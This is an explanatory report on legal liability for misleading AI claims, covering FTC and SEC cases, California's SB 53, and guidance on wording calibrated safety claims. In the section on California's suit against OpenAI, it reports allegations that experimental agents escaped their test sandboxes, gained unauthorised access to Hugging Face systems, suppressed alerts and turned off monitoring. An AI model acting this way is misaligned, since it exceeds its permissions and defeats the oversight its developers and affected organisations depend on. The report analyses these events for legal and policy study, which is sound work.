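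WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) explains that when Pieces advertises a metric, the settlement requires it either to state what the metric means and how it was calculated, or to hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. Pieces must also disclose known limitations and possible misuses. These terms are close to what Article 13 will require in Europe.

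### Claims made to investors

A company that exaggerates its AI to investors may violate Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud. The rule prohibits untrue statements of material fact, and the omission of material facts needed to keep other statements from being misleading. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For uncertain events, courts consider both the probability and the size of the effect. A 5 per cent chance of losing the main product could therefore be material even though a 90 per cent chance of losing one small customer isn't.

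Companies can often stay silent, but when they do make a statement, they can't leave out facts that would make it misleading. If the invented assistant company tells investors that its model refused 1,000 harmful requests, but omits an earlier batch in which the model failed to refuse 40, its statement is literally true and probably misleading. Opinions have more protection. "We believe the assistant is safe" isn't a lie just because the assistant later fails, but it can still mislead if the company never tested the assistant and investors would assume it had.

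Unlike the FTC, the SEC has to prove intent or recklessness under this rule, though negligence is enough for some of its other charges. The SEC calls false claims about using AI "AI washing".

In March 2024 the SEC settled its first two cases over misleading AI claims, both against investment advisers. Delphia had told the public that its AI learned from clients' data to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". The SEC (2024) found that Delphia had no such capability and fined it $225,000. Global Predictions paid $175,000 over claims that included being the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Its client contract also contained an unlawful "hedge clause", a disclaimer limiting its liability. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

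Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, raised over $42 million for an app that was supposed to buy things online without human help, according to the SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025). He allegedly told one investor that the app automated more than 90 per cent of purchases. The DOJ, which brought criminal charges, alleges that the true rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines typed in the orders. Prosecutors also allege that he restricted access to the dashboard showing the automation rate and told employees it was a trade secret.

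This would be material because software can complete another purchase at almost no cost, whereas a call centre needs more staff as orders increase. An investor who believed the 90 per cent figure would therefore have underestimated what it would cost the company to grow.

Saniger has not been convicted. MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reports that he pleaded not guilty in December 2025 and was released on a $250,000 bond. The SEC wants him to repay his gains, pay a penalty and accept a ban on running public companies. Each criminal charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

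### What changed under the current FTC

The FTC has had a Republican majority since early 2025, and the White House has told it to avoid burdening AI companies. In December 2025, the FTC withdrew its order against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate product reviews. Inside Privacy describes this as the FTC's first action under the government's AI Action Plan, which calls for a review of old orders.

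The FTC's complaint against Rytr was that customers might use its tool to write fake reviews, not that Rytr had exaggerated what the tool could do. Setting the order aside was therefore less of a retreat on overclaims than it might seem. In the *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners say the complaint didn't even allege that anyone had published a fake review. They add that companies should answer for deceiving consumers about what their AI can do, and cite DoNotPay as an example.

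On 26 August 2026 the FTC finalized its orders against Cox Media Group, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works. The firms had sold small businesses an "Active Listening" service that supposedly used AI to pick up conversations from phones and smart speakers, then showed ads to people nearby. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data. It said the companies were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup, and that the lists didn't reliably match the areas customers had paid for.

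The companies also claimed that consumers had opted in by clicking through various apps' terms of service. The FTC did not accept this as consent to recording people in their homes, and noted that the service would have been illegal if it had worked. Cox will pay $880,000 and the others $25,000 each, a total of $930,000.

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a new use of deception law. Its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) warns that a company may deceive consumers if it steers its model's output against their reasonable expectations, even to comply with a state law such as Colorado's. The company might avoid deceiving them by openly stating the model's aims. According to Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), the reasoning is that AI companies have long marketed their products as giving the best answer they can, and the statement quotes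 some of that marketing.

Under the proposal, the FTC would treat the net impression of a company's marketing as a promise about every answer the model gives. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that the proposal doesn't identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer, and that choosing what a chatbot says is editing, which the First Amendment protects. The lack of a specific advertisement is a serious gap. A company that promises "the most accurate answers" has made a claim that can be checked, but "helpful assistant" is much closer to puffery. The proposal could also let the FTC call a change to a model deceptive when state law requires the developer to make it. Public comments closed on 31 July.

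According to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*, the SEC's head of enforcement has named as priorities both fraud that uses AI to deceive people on social media and companies' failure to properly disclose how they use AI. After the Nate charges, DLA Piper (2025) concluded that prosecutors were still pursuing AI fraud despite the general mood of deregulation.

### Do the penalties deter?

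The ten companies described above that settled paid a total of about $1.5 million, and four of them paid nothing. Techdirt calls DoNotPay's $193,000 "small potatoes", and it is less than 1 per cent of the more than $25 million the company had raised from investors.

An overclaim pays, in crude terms, when

*G* > *q* × *S*

where *G* is what the company gains from it, *q* is the chance of getting caught and *S* is the cost if that happens. If one company in ten gets caught, a $193,000 payment is an expected cost of $19,300. A company could earn that back from a handful of new contracts. Regulators can also choose to take less than the law allows. Texas could have sought up to $10,000 per violation from Pieces, according to Privacy World (2024), and settled for disclosure.

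The counterargument is that the payment is the smallest part of *S*. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can fine one up to $53,088 per violation for breaking an order. If a court counted 200 advertisements as separate violations, the maximum would be over $10 million. The Cox orders last 20 years and, as PPC Land points out, require the companies to keep any test or analysis that contradicts their claims and to produce it within ten days of a request. That would make it risky to repeat an exaggeration and hide the evidence against it.

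Schools made up half of Evolv's business, and the settlement let some of them cancel multi-year contracts. Melissa Holyoak, a commissioner who supported the complaint, objected to giving schools a unilateral right to cancel (Holyoak, 2024). Other vendors would probably fear cancellation more than any other sanction in these cases, since it takes away sales that the claim may have won.

Nobody seems to have measured whether these penalties reduce overclaiming, and the known cases leave out vendors who weren't caught. Judging only by their terms, the orders probably do restrain the companies that sign them. They give a small vendor that has never dealt with a regulator little reason to test its product before advertising it, particularly while the FTC has only two of its five commissioners and a long list of other work. Founders who lie to investors have more to fear because they can go to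 prison. So the present system deters lying about whether the AI exists much better than it deters advertising an untested figure such as "98 per cent". Larger developers have mostly avoided penalties so far, though California's suit against OpenAI may change that.

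## Frontier developers' safety statements before the law

The California Legislature wrote *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, specifically for the safety claims of companies that train the largest AI models. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. In November the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over its public statements about safety, but relied mainly on older laws.

### What SB 53 forbids developers to say

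SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year are "large" frontier developers, which must publish a safety framework and comply with it.

| Provision | Who it covers | What the text says |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statements about risk | All frontier developers | They "shall not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or about how they manage it |
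| Statements about the framework | Large frontier developers | The same ban covers statements about "its implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework" |
| Exemption | Both of the above | A developer escapes both bans if its statement was "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances" |
| Penalty | Large frontier developers | Up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity; only the attorney general can sue for it |

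"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The first ban would not normally cover a false claim that a chatbot never gives bad medical advice, or a claim about a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

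Neither ban is limited to the documents developers must publish, so a statement in a blog post or interview could presumably break the law too. SB 53 doesn't define "materially", but courts may borrow the meaning from advertising and securities law.

The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no fine under this clause.

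According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators responded to opposition to an earlier, stricter draft by adding the exemption for honest and reasonable statements, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

### Three statements and the exemption

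Suppose the invented assistant company is a large frontier developer and makes three statements about catastrophic risk.

The first is a forecast: "We do not expect version 5 to be able to attack a well-defended power grid." Six months later, testers find that it can. The company is exempt if its staff believed the forecast and had decent grounds for it, such as the results of earlier versions. It would probably lose the exemption if its own hacking experts had predicted the opposite and managers had ignored them.

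The second is an assurance: "We monitor every experimental agent around the clock." The executive who wrote it believed it but never asked the monitoring team, which would have said that its system covers only half the agents. The statement was made in good faith but probably wasn't reasonable. The exemption requires both, so good faith alone doesn't protect the company.

The third statement, "We have published reports on 12 incidents in which our agents escaped from a test," is true but selective, because the company knows of 40. To win, the state would have to show that the sentence misleads readers into assuming that 12 is roughly the total. A writer who knew about the other 28 would find it hard to claim good faith, but if those were trivial, the omission might not be material. Adding "out of 40" would have avoided the problem.

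The exemption fits calibrated claims fairly well, since it protects a company that relied on good evidence and turned out to be wrong. It works less well for unsupported claims that happen to be true. If a company announces that its model can't help anyone build a weapon, and this is true but the company never tested it, the statement isn't false. The state would have to argue that the statement misled people about the evidence, whereas under advertising law the lack of evidence would be enough.

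### New York, Illinois and the European Union

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes signs of a consensus on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, citing laws in California, New York and Illinois as examples.

Illinois's SB 315 has a similar ban and exemption, but penalties can reach $3 million for repeat violations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same maximum penalties. The version first passed in 2025 only forbade large developers to "knowingly" make false or materially misleading statements about their required documents, which would have excused the executive who never asked the monitoring team. Legislators have since rewritten the act to follow California's text closely.

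Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. Because the rule covers incomplete information, a selective answer is easier to punish than it is under SB 53. The rule doesn't cover a misleading blog post, which would be a matter for consumer law.

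### The missing risk tiers

SB 53 lets each developer write its own safety framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers the risks of hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines three tiers for each risk except manipulation. A model in the second tier for loss of control, for example, can reliably evade several methods of detection.

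In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, compared the framework with the system cards OpenAI had published since. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not assigned a tier to any of three releases: the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI broke SB 53 at least three times.

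OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. It says the newer document explains how its practices fit particular regulations. The Midas Project points out that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control.

The dispute depends on a few phrases in the newer framework, where OpenAI wrote that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and publishes "details of these assessments" when a model launches. It didn't expressly promise to publish the tiers. The Astra system card also includes tests relevant to loss of control, such as Apollo's. But SB 53 separately requires a large developer to publish summaries of the risk assessments it makes under its framework, along with the results. If OpenAI assigned a tier, it probably belongs among those results.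 If OpenAI didn't assign one, it should be able to explain why assigning one was inappropriate or impracticable. The complaint therefore looks strongest on loss of control, where OpenAI can't rely on the older framework.

In February, according to Fortune (2026), the watchdog group the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had released a model with high hacking ability without the safeguards against misbehaviour that its Preparedness Framework seemed to require. OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

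The Midas Project could make both complaints only because OpenAI had made fairly specific commitments. If OpenAI had promised merely to "assess loss of control appropriately", outsiders would have had almost nothing to check. Company lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer vague frameworks, and according to the Assembly committee's analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. The state could counter this by holding developers to the law's requirement that a framework describe how they define their thresholds.

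### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. In July, experimental OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay inside a test gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Much of the case concerns what OpenAI told people about its testing. The table draws on the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* and, for the last row, on Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

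| What the state says OpenAI told the public | What the state alleges |
| --- | --- |
| It tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight | For weeks it ignored or missed signs that agents had got out, and it learned of the July attack from Hugging Face, days later |
| Its sandboxes, or isolated test environments, were strong enough to stop models from escaping and doing damage | It tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable" environment |
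| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It broke its own internal policies and left out or removed protections during experiments |
| It had lost control of agents in 27 incidents | It has admitted to the state that there were more than 80 |

No court has ruled on any of this, but some of the facts may be undisputed. According to Xinhua, OpenAI acknowledged in August that its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them. A central question is therefore what OpenAI had promised.

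The introduction to the complaint mostly paraphrases OpenAI's assurances, though the exact wording will matter. The security section of the company's framework shows how such assurances can be worded. It states that "environments are continuously monitored" and that "model execution is sandboxed", with outgoing connections restricted by default. The first phrase comes from a passage about protecting models and other critical assets, and the second from an entry about untrustworthy staff, so OpenAI could argue that neither was a promise about what its agents would do. But an ordinary reader of "continuously monitored" would probably assume that OpenAI would notice if its agents escaped. OpenAI could have prevented that inference by stating which environments it monitored and what it was looking for.

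The figures of 27 and 80 resemble the selective statement about 12 incidents. Whether the smaller number misled anyone depends on whether OpenAI presented it as the total and whether both counts use the same definition of an incident.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state's complaint also cites OpenAI's later admission, in October, that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. The complaint further cites OpenAI research published about a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

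### The legal grounds

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice can be "fraudulent" under this law if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company didn't intend to. The other claim is public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI said, so OpenAI could lose on it even if all its statements were accurate.

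The complaint's caption cites these two laws but not SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still support a claim, because the ban on "unlawful" practices lets a plaintiff rely on a breach of another statute. Suing under the older law has advantages for the state because that law has no exemption for statements made reasonably and in good faith, and SB 53 expressly preserves remedies under other laws.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the July incident, because the law focuses mostly on incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. OpenAI could therefore have kept quiet about the incident, but the law barred it from making a materially misleading statement about how it managed catastrophic risk.

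The state wants court orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the alleged danger to the public. It also wants OpenAI to repay money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the practices. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. At that rate, 400 violations by one defendant would match a single maximum penalty under SB 53. The total could still be large, since California courts have sometimes counted each copy of a deceptive brochure as a separate violation. For a company of OpenAI's size, though, the orders would probably matter more than the penalties.

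OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. It pointed out that since July it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. These steps are relevant to whether the public is still in danger. But the response doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI's earlier assurances were misleading, since a company can mislead people about a problem its rivals also have.

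The filing is the latest reported step in court. On 22 November Bonta defended the suit in a newsletter, writing that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### Do such suits discourage disclosure?

The state built part of its case on OpenAI's own disclosures, which could discourage other developers from disclosing incidents. KQED noted in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment. A rival with as many incidents might have avoided a lawsuit by never mentioning them, so OpenAI's complaint about being singled out has some merit.

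The main reply is that the law doesn't let developers stay silent. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish its framework and, with each new frontier model, summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must also regularly send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Failing to publish a required document carries the same maximum penalty as making a misleading statement.

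This works for risk assessments but not for incidents like the one in July, which developers generally don't have to report. They may well disclose less about such incidents after this suit. However, the state mainly objects to the assurances OpenAI gave beforehand, and a developer that had promised less could publish the same incident reports with less legal risk.

A wider duty to report incidents would take away developers' choice about whether to report them. Fortune (2026) reports that in August OpenAI itself asked California to go further in a related area, by requiring developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing.

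### Who checks the statements

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes the thinking behind SB 53. Because companies have most of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies then verify their claims. The report calls the law a critical first step, but concludes that California needs stronger institutions for evaluating models and must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The report discloses that some contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the law, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives incident reports.

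So far the state has trusted developers' statements much more than it has verified them. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, and predicts that enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. That prediction has largely held in the first year. A watchdog spotted the missing tiers by reading public documents, and Bonta's office had to subpoena OpenAI on 30 September to find out about its other incidents.

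Even the subpoena may not have produced much evidence. The state alleges that OpenAI answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Bonta sued less than seven weeks after serving the subpoena, so the state still lacked much of the evidence it would need to check OpenAI's statements. Illinois will get such evidence more regularly from 2028, when its annual audits begin.

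## How to word a claim so that it matches its evidence

Much of California's case against OpenAI depends on what readers would infer from a few general assurances. Engineers, accountants and device makers have each developed more careful ways to word assurances, and AI developers can borrow from all of them.

| | Safety case | Financial audit opinion | American medical device label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
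| Who fixes the wording | The developer, often within a standard notation | Standard-setters; the auditor picks from a few opinions | The manufacturer, within the FDA's rules |
| How strength is graded | By the top claim, sometimes with a confidence level | Reasonable or limited assurance, and four possible outcomes | By the claimed use, and by whether the FDA cleared or approved the device |
| How limits appear | Context boxes, side-claims and accepted doubts | "In all material respects", "except for" | Indications, contraindications, warnings and precautions |
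| Evidence for each grade | No general rule, though some industries set tasks for each integrity level | Enough for a high level of assurance, or less for limited assurance | Comparison with an older device for clearance; direct evidence of safety and effectiveness for approval |
| What ends the claim | A new defeater, or a change in the system or its use | Usually nothing, because the opinion covers a past period | A new intended use or a significant change, which may need fresh review |
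| Who punishes misuse | The industry's regulator, if it has one | Audit oversight bodies and securities regulators | The FDA |

AI developers could adopt several of these practices immediately. Accountants use "except for" to put an exception in the same sentence as the conclusion, so a press officer can't easily drop it. Device makers match their evidence to the use they claim. Safety engineers write down the doubts they couldn't resolve.

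Other features depend on things that AI lacks. An auditor can write "present fairly" because detailed accounting rules give the phrase a meaning, but no such rules define "safe". The sensitivity figure on a device label is useful as long as the hospital's copy behaves like the one the manufacturer tested, but a developer may change a chatbot every month. "In our opinion" carries weight partly because an accountant who abuses it can lose the right to practise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposed the AI Assurance Levels, calls for shared criteria and accredited AI auditors, but neither was in place when it was written. For now, an AI claim has to spell out much that an audit opinion leaves to the standards, so it will usually be longer.

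### Seven parts of a calibrated claim

No regulator requires the seven parts below. They are a proposal, and most of them come from published ones.

| Part | For the 1,000 requests | What a reader might otherwise do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Property | Refusing harmful requests | Take a narrow measurement for general safety |
| Scope | Version 4.1, filter on, English, requests like those in the log | Apply the result to a different product or use |
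| Measured result, with its uncertainty | 1,000 of 1,000 refused; failure rate below 0.3 per cent (95 per cent upper limit) | Read "none in the test" as "none" |
| What nobody tested | Other languages; attackers who adapt | Take silence for a good result |
| Who tested, with what access and interests | The company's own staff, with full access | Mistake self-assessment for an outside check |
| Confidence and the main remaining doubt | Fairly high for similar requests; the log may lack disguised attempts | Trust a guess as much as a well-founded result |
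| What ends the claim | 30 June 2027, or any change to the model, filter or tools | Rely on an out-of-date result |

Li treats a claim's strength and its boundary as separate things to adjust, so the result and the scope have separate rows. Samadi's six-part test also includes the threat model, the threshold and the decision that follows. A company that offers a claim as a reason for releasing a model should add those. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to explain each exclusion, for example by stating that there wasn't enough time or that the company refused access, which would rightly worry a reader more.

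The measured result is easy to get wrong even with exact counts. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 test prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card didn't give the number of bad responses. Users receive responses, so the share of bad responses matters most to them, and readers can't calculate it from the card. In a preliminary review of nine developers' documents, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outputs and the exact number of trials.

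Kaur also proposes a "claims ladder", which shows how strong a claim a given number of trials can support. Suppose a reader is unsure whether the assistant fails on 1 per cent of requests or 0.5 per cent. By Kaur's formula, 1,000 refusals in a row shift the odds about 150-fold towards the lower rate. If the choice is between 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, the same result shifts the odds less than twofold. So the company has strong evidence about common failures and very little about rare ones, and it should avoid any wording that covers both.

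The "95 per cent" in the result allows for bad luck in drawing the sample but not for faults in the log. The company therefore still needs the confidence row, and has to describe any doubt about the log in words.

A developer may also be more confident than its readers can be, because it has evidence they can't see. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, require authors to list every safety claim in their papers with its scope and the material needed to check it.

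| Who can examine the evidence | What the claim can do |
| --- | --- |
| Anyone | Count as ordinary scientific support |
| Approved reviewers, in confidence | Count as strong but qualified support |
| Nobody outside | Appear as context, but not as grounds for calling a model below a danger threshold or fit for release |

This would suit system cards too. The drawback is that a company with excellent secret evidence would have to sound less sure than it is, but it could make the stronger claim by letting a reviewer examine the evidence.

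### One test, four readers

Suppose the company ran its test from 5 to 9 October 2026 and published the method. In a safety case, it might write:

> We claim with 95 per cent confidence that version 4.1, with the filter on, refuses at least 99.7 per cent of English requests like the harmful ones in our log, because it refused all 1,000 random requests in the test. An unresolved defeater is that the log contains only attempts that somebody recognised as harmful, so disguised attempts that succeeded may be missing from it. The claim therefore stands for requests like those in the log, but it does not yet support the parent claim that the assistant is safe against misuse.

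As with the wartime planes that never came back, the attacks that worked best may be the ones missing from the data.

The system card needs more detail, because its readers include people who might repeat the test:

> Our staff drew 1,000 harmful requests at random from English-language attempts in our log and sent each once to version 4.1 with the filter on. The model refused all of them. For similar requests, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 0.3 per cent. We did not test other languages, the model without its filter, or attackers who adapt after a refusal. Our main concern is that the log may lack disguised attempts that nobody noticed. No outside group has repeated the test. The result does not cover later versions.

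A buyer may read only one or two lines of vendor documentation, so the conditions have to come first:

> In our own test in October 2026, version 4.1 with its filter on refused all 1,000 harmful English requests we sent. Up to 3 in 1,000 similar requests might still succeed, and we have not tested other languages or persistent attackers.

A hospital that expects 10,000 such requests a year can use this wording to work out that it should plan for up to about 30 failures, which it could not do with "safe against misuse".

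An auditor who has checked the records could write:

> In our opinion, the company's statement that version 4.1 refused all 1,000 requests in its October 2026 test is accurate in all material respects, and the company followed its published method. We examined every exchange and interviewed the staff who chose the requests. We did not run our own test, and we express no opinion on whether the assistant is safe. Readers should not apply this result to the product after 30 June 2027, or after any change to the model, the filter or its tools.

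The last sentence is there because readers will use a finding about a finished test to judge the product they have now.

### Changing one fact at a time

| New fact | Words that must go | Words that must come in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One of the 1,000 requests succeeds | "refused all 1,000"; "0.3 per cent" | "refused 999 of 1,000"; "0.47 per cent"; what the request was |
| An outside group runs the test instead of the company | "our own test"; "no outside group" | The group's name, who paid it, what access it had, and whether the company could block publication |
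| The company releases version 4.2 | Any suggestion that the result describes the current product | "We have not repeated this test on version 4.2" |

One failure hardly changes the statistics. For a reader choosing between failure rates of 1 and 0.5 per cent, 999 refusals and one failure still shift the odds about 77-fold towards the lower rate. The wording changes much more, because the company can no longer say that it found no failures. It should also describe the failure, since a request for help with a prank and a request for a nerve agent would both count as one in 1,000. If the company then adjusts the filter to block that request, it can't go back to writing "all 1,000", because the new configuration needs a new random sample.

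The auditor could still give a clean opinion if the company reported 999 refusals, because the opinion is about whether the company described its test accurately. If the company kept claiming 1,000, the auditor would have to give an adverse opinion.

Changing the tester does not change the 0.3 per cent limit, but "independently tested" alone would leave out who paid for the test, what access the testers had and whether they had the right to publish. If the outside group tested a fresh random sample of 1,000 as well as the company's, again with no failures, the combined samples would lower the limit to 0.15 per cent.

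Every sentence about version 4.1 stays true when version 4.2 comes out, so the company can easily leave the old result on its website. It may also want to claim that version 4.2 is at least as safe as version 4.1. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* calls this a "marginal safety claim" and suggests it for cases where nobody can quantify absolute safety. But 1,000 refusals out of 1,000 for each version wouldn't support the claim very well. Version 4.2 could fail 20 times as often as version 4.1, with a failure rate of 0.2 per cent compared with 0.01 per cent, and still have a 13 per cent chance of a perfect score.

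### Phrases to define or avoid

| Phrase | What it leaves open | A better version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Safe" | Against what, and how safe is enough | Name the harm and the limit: "refused at least 99.7 per cent of…" |
| "Verified" | Whether somebody read the report, repeated the test or proved a theorem | "X reran the test and got the same result" |
| "No evidence of" | Whether anybody looked | "We ran a test that catches this about 80 per cent of the time, and it found nothing" |
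| "Low risk" | How low, of what, and over what period | A range, marked as a judgement if it is one |
| "Refuses 94% of harmful prompts" | Which prompts, which version, and who or what judged the answers | Add all three, or link to them |
| "State of the art" | Whether the model is better, or merely first on average | "Has the highest average score on this benchmark" |

*Position* (Oh, 2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, examined whether results on ten public leaderboards support the phrase "state of the art". It compared the leading models in pairs and checked whether the model with the better average was ahead by more than a trivial margin, won on more than 60 per cent of the tasks, and would keep its lead if up to a fifth of the tasks were removed. More than half of the comparisons failed at least one check. On MMLU, a well-known set of exam questions, failures were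 most common among the top ten models, where companies are most likely to claim "state of the art".

Oh suggests "ranks first on this benchmark" instead, but concedes that readers may soon take it as the same boast. Oh therefore also wants authors to report how often the model won and by how much. Likewise, every replacement in the table helps only if it comes with a fact.

### Saying too little

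Suppose the company has 1,000 test results for English and none for Welsh, and it writes, "Our assistant may refuse certain harmful requests, but AI can make mistakes and results may vary." The statement is true, but it leaves out the good evidence for English, and readers can't tell that the main doubt is about Welsh. A writer can avoid this by tying each hedge to a specific doubt and deleting any hedge that has none.

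"AI can make mistakes" is the usual warning under a chatbot's text box. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with fuller warnings in an experiment with 500 American adults. One group saw only the standard line, beneath sample health conversations. The others first read a series of cards that described particular risks, each with an example. Some cards were specific to health, and some came with an explanation of how language models work.

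The cards lowered average trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. The health-specific cards lowered it more than the general ones, while the explanations made no significant difference. But people who read the cards were no more confident about deciding when to rely on AI. They averaged 3.85, against 3.97 for those who saw only the standard line, and the difference wasn't significant.

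So specific warnings can change how people feel about a system without helping them decide when to use it. The experiment didn't show that the standard line is useless, because every group saw at least that line. It also didn't test whether the lower level of trust was closer to the right one. People had to spend at least five seconds on each card and rate its importance, so some of the effect may come from paying attention rather than from the wording.

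Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Seventy per cent already thought that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, so the standard warning is not news to most people. Respondents disliked general warnings and were more favourable to advice to check the results. The researchers work at Google and the Ad Council, and their survey measured which messages people liked, not which they would act on. Even so, advice such as "check doses against the package leaflet" gives readers a specific way to check.

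*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) suggests that disclaimers can backfire by making a system seem honest. At least one participant said this, but the evidence is weak, and the subtitle, *How AI Disclaimers Create Overconfidence*, is an overclaim. The study had 52 participants, and moving the disclaimer or putting it in bold made no significant difference. People who saw no disclaimer rated its influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, nearly as high as the 3.40 from those who saw it in bold, so the question probably didn't measure influence.

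### Silence and liability

*The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to classify what British listed companies wrote about AI in 9,821 annual reports. In 2025, 41.2 per cent of the reports mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3 per cent described how the risk arises and what the company is doing about it. Pure boilerplate, such as "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business", was fairly rare. Most of the reports that mentioned a risk named a particular area, such as regulation, but gave no further detail.

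The model's ratings are approximate, and the researchers checked them against answers that one person prepared, but the gap is too wide for these limitations to explain easily. Reports of actual harm were almost absent, and after checking by hand, the researchers found only four in the whole collection that described an incident AI had caused. That can't be a fair count of what went wrong, so a reader can infer almost nothing from a company's silence.

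Companies may be vague because a specific statement could be used against them in court. Jaworski and Sutton list this as one of several explanations, along with immature risk management and the habits of annual reports, but their data can't distinguish between them. They cite *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) for the same pattern in American filings. That paper points out that false or incomplete statements in those filings can lead to enforcement, private lawsuits or even criminal charges. This gives companies a reason to be careful, but it doesn't show that fear of liability causes the vagueness.

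A British comparison is slight evidence against the simple theory that legal exposure mainly silences companies. On London's Main Market, 57.8 per cent of company reports mentioned AI risk, compared with 6.4 per cent on AIM, a junior market with lighter rules. If the theory were right, we might expect the more heavily regulated companies to say less. But they are also bigger, and rules that require disclosure work differently from the threat of a lawsuit.

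Vagueness isn't a reliable legal defence, since an American advertiser may have to substantiate every reasonable meaning of a word it leaves undefined. The 1,000-request result, stated with its limits, is probably easier to defend than "safe". Lawmakers could help by protecting honest, reasonable statements, as California does for claims about catastrophic risk. A developer that reports no failures can also say why: "we did not test this", "we tested this and are withholding the result", or "we tested this and found no failures". Samadi gives little or no credit for what a document leaves out, but partial credit for a redaction if the document explains what is missing and why.

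### The risk of ritual

Any list of required parts can turn into a form that people fill in without thinking. Developers would copy last year's entry, lawyers would agree on a harmless sentence for "main remaining doubt", and readers would learn to skip it. Kaur's template for reporting a test with no failures has 22 fields, and a small vendor might answer most of them with "not applicable". Brundage and colleagues similarly worry that rigid audit standards encourage box-ticking, while loose ones let companies shop for a friendly auditor.

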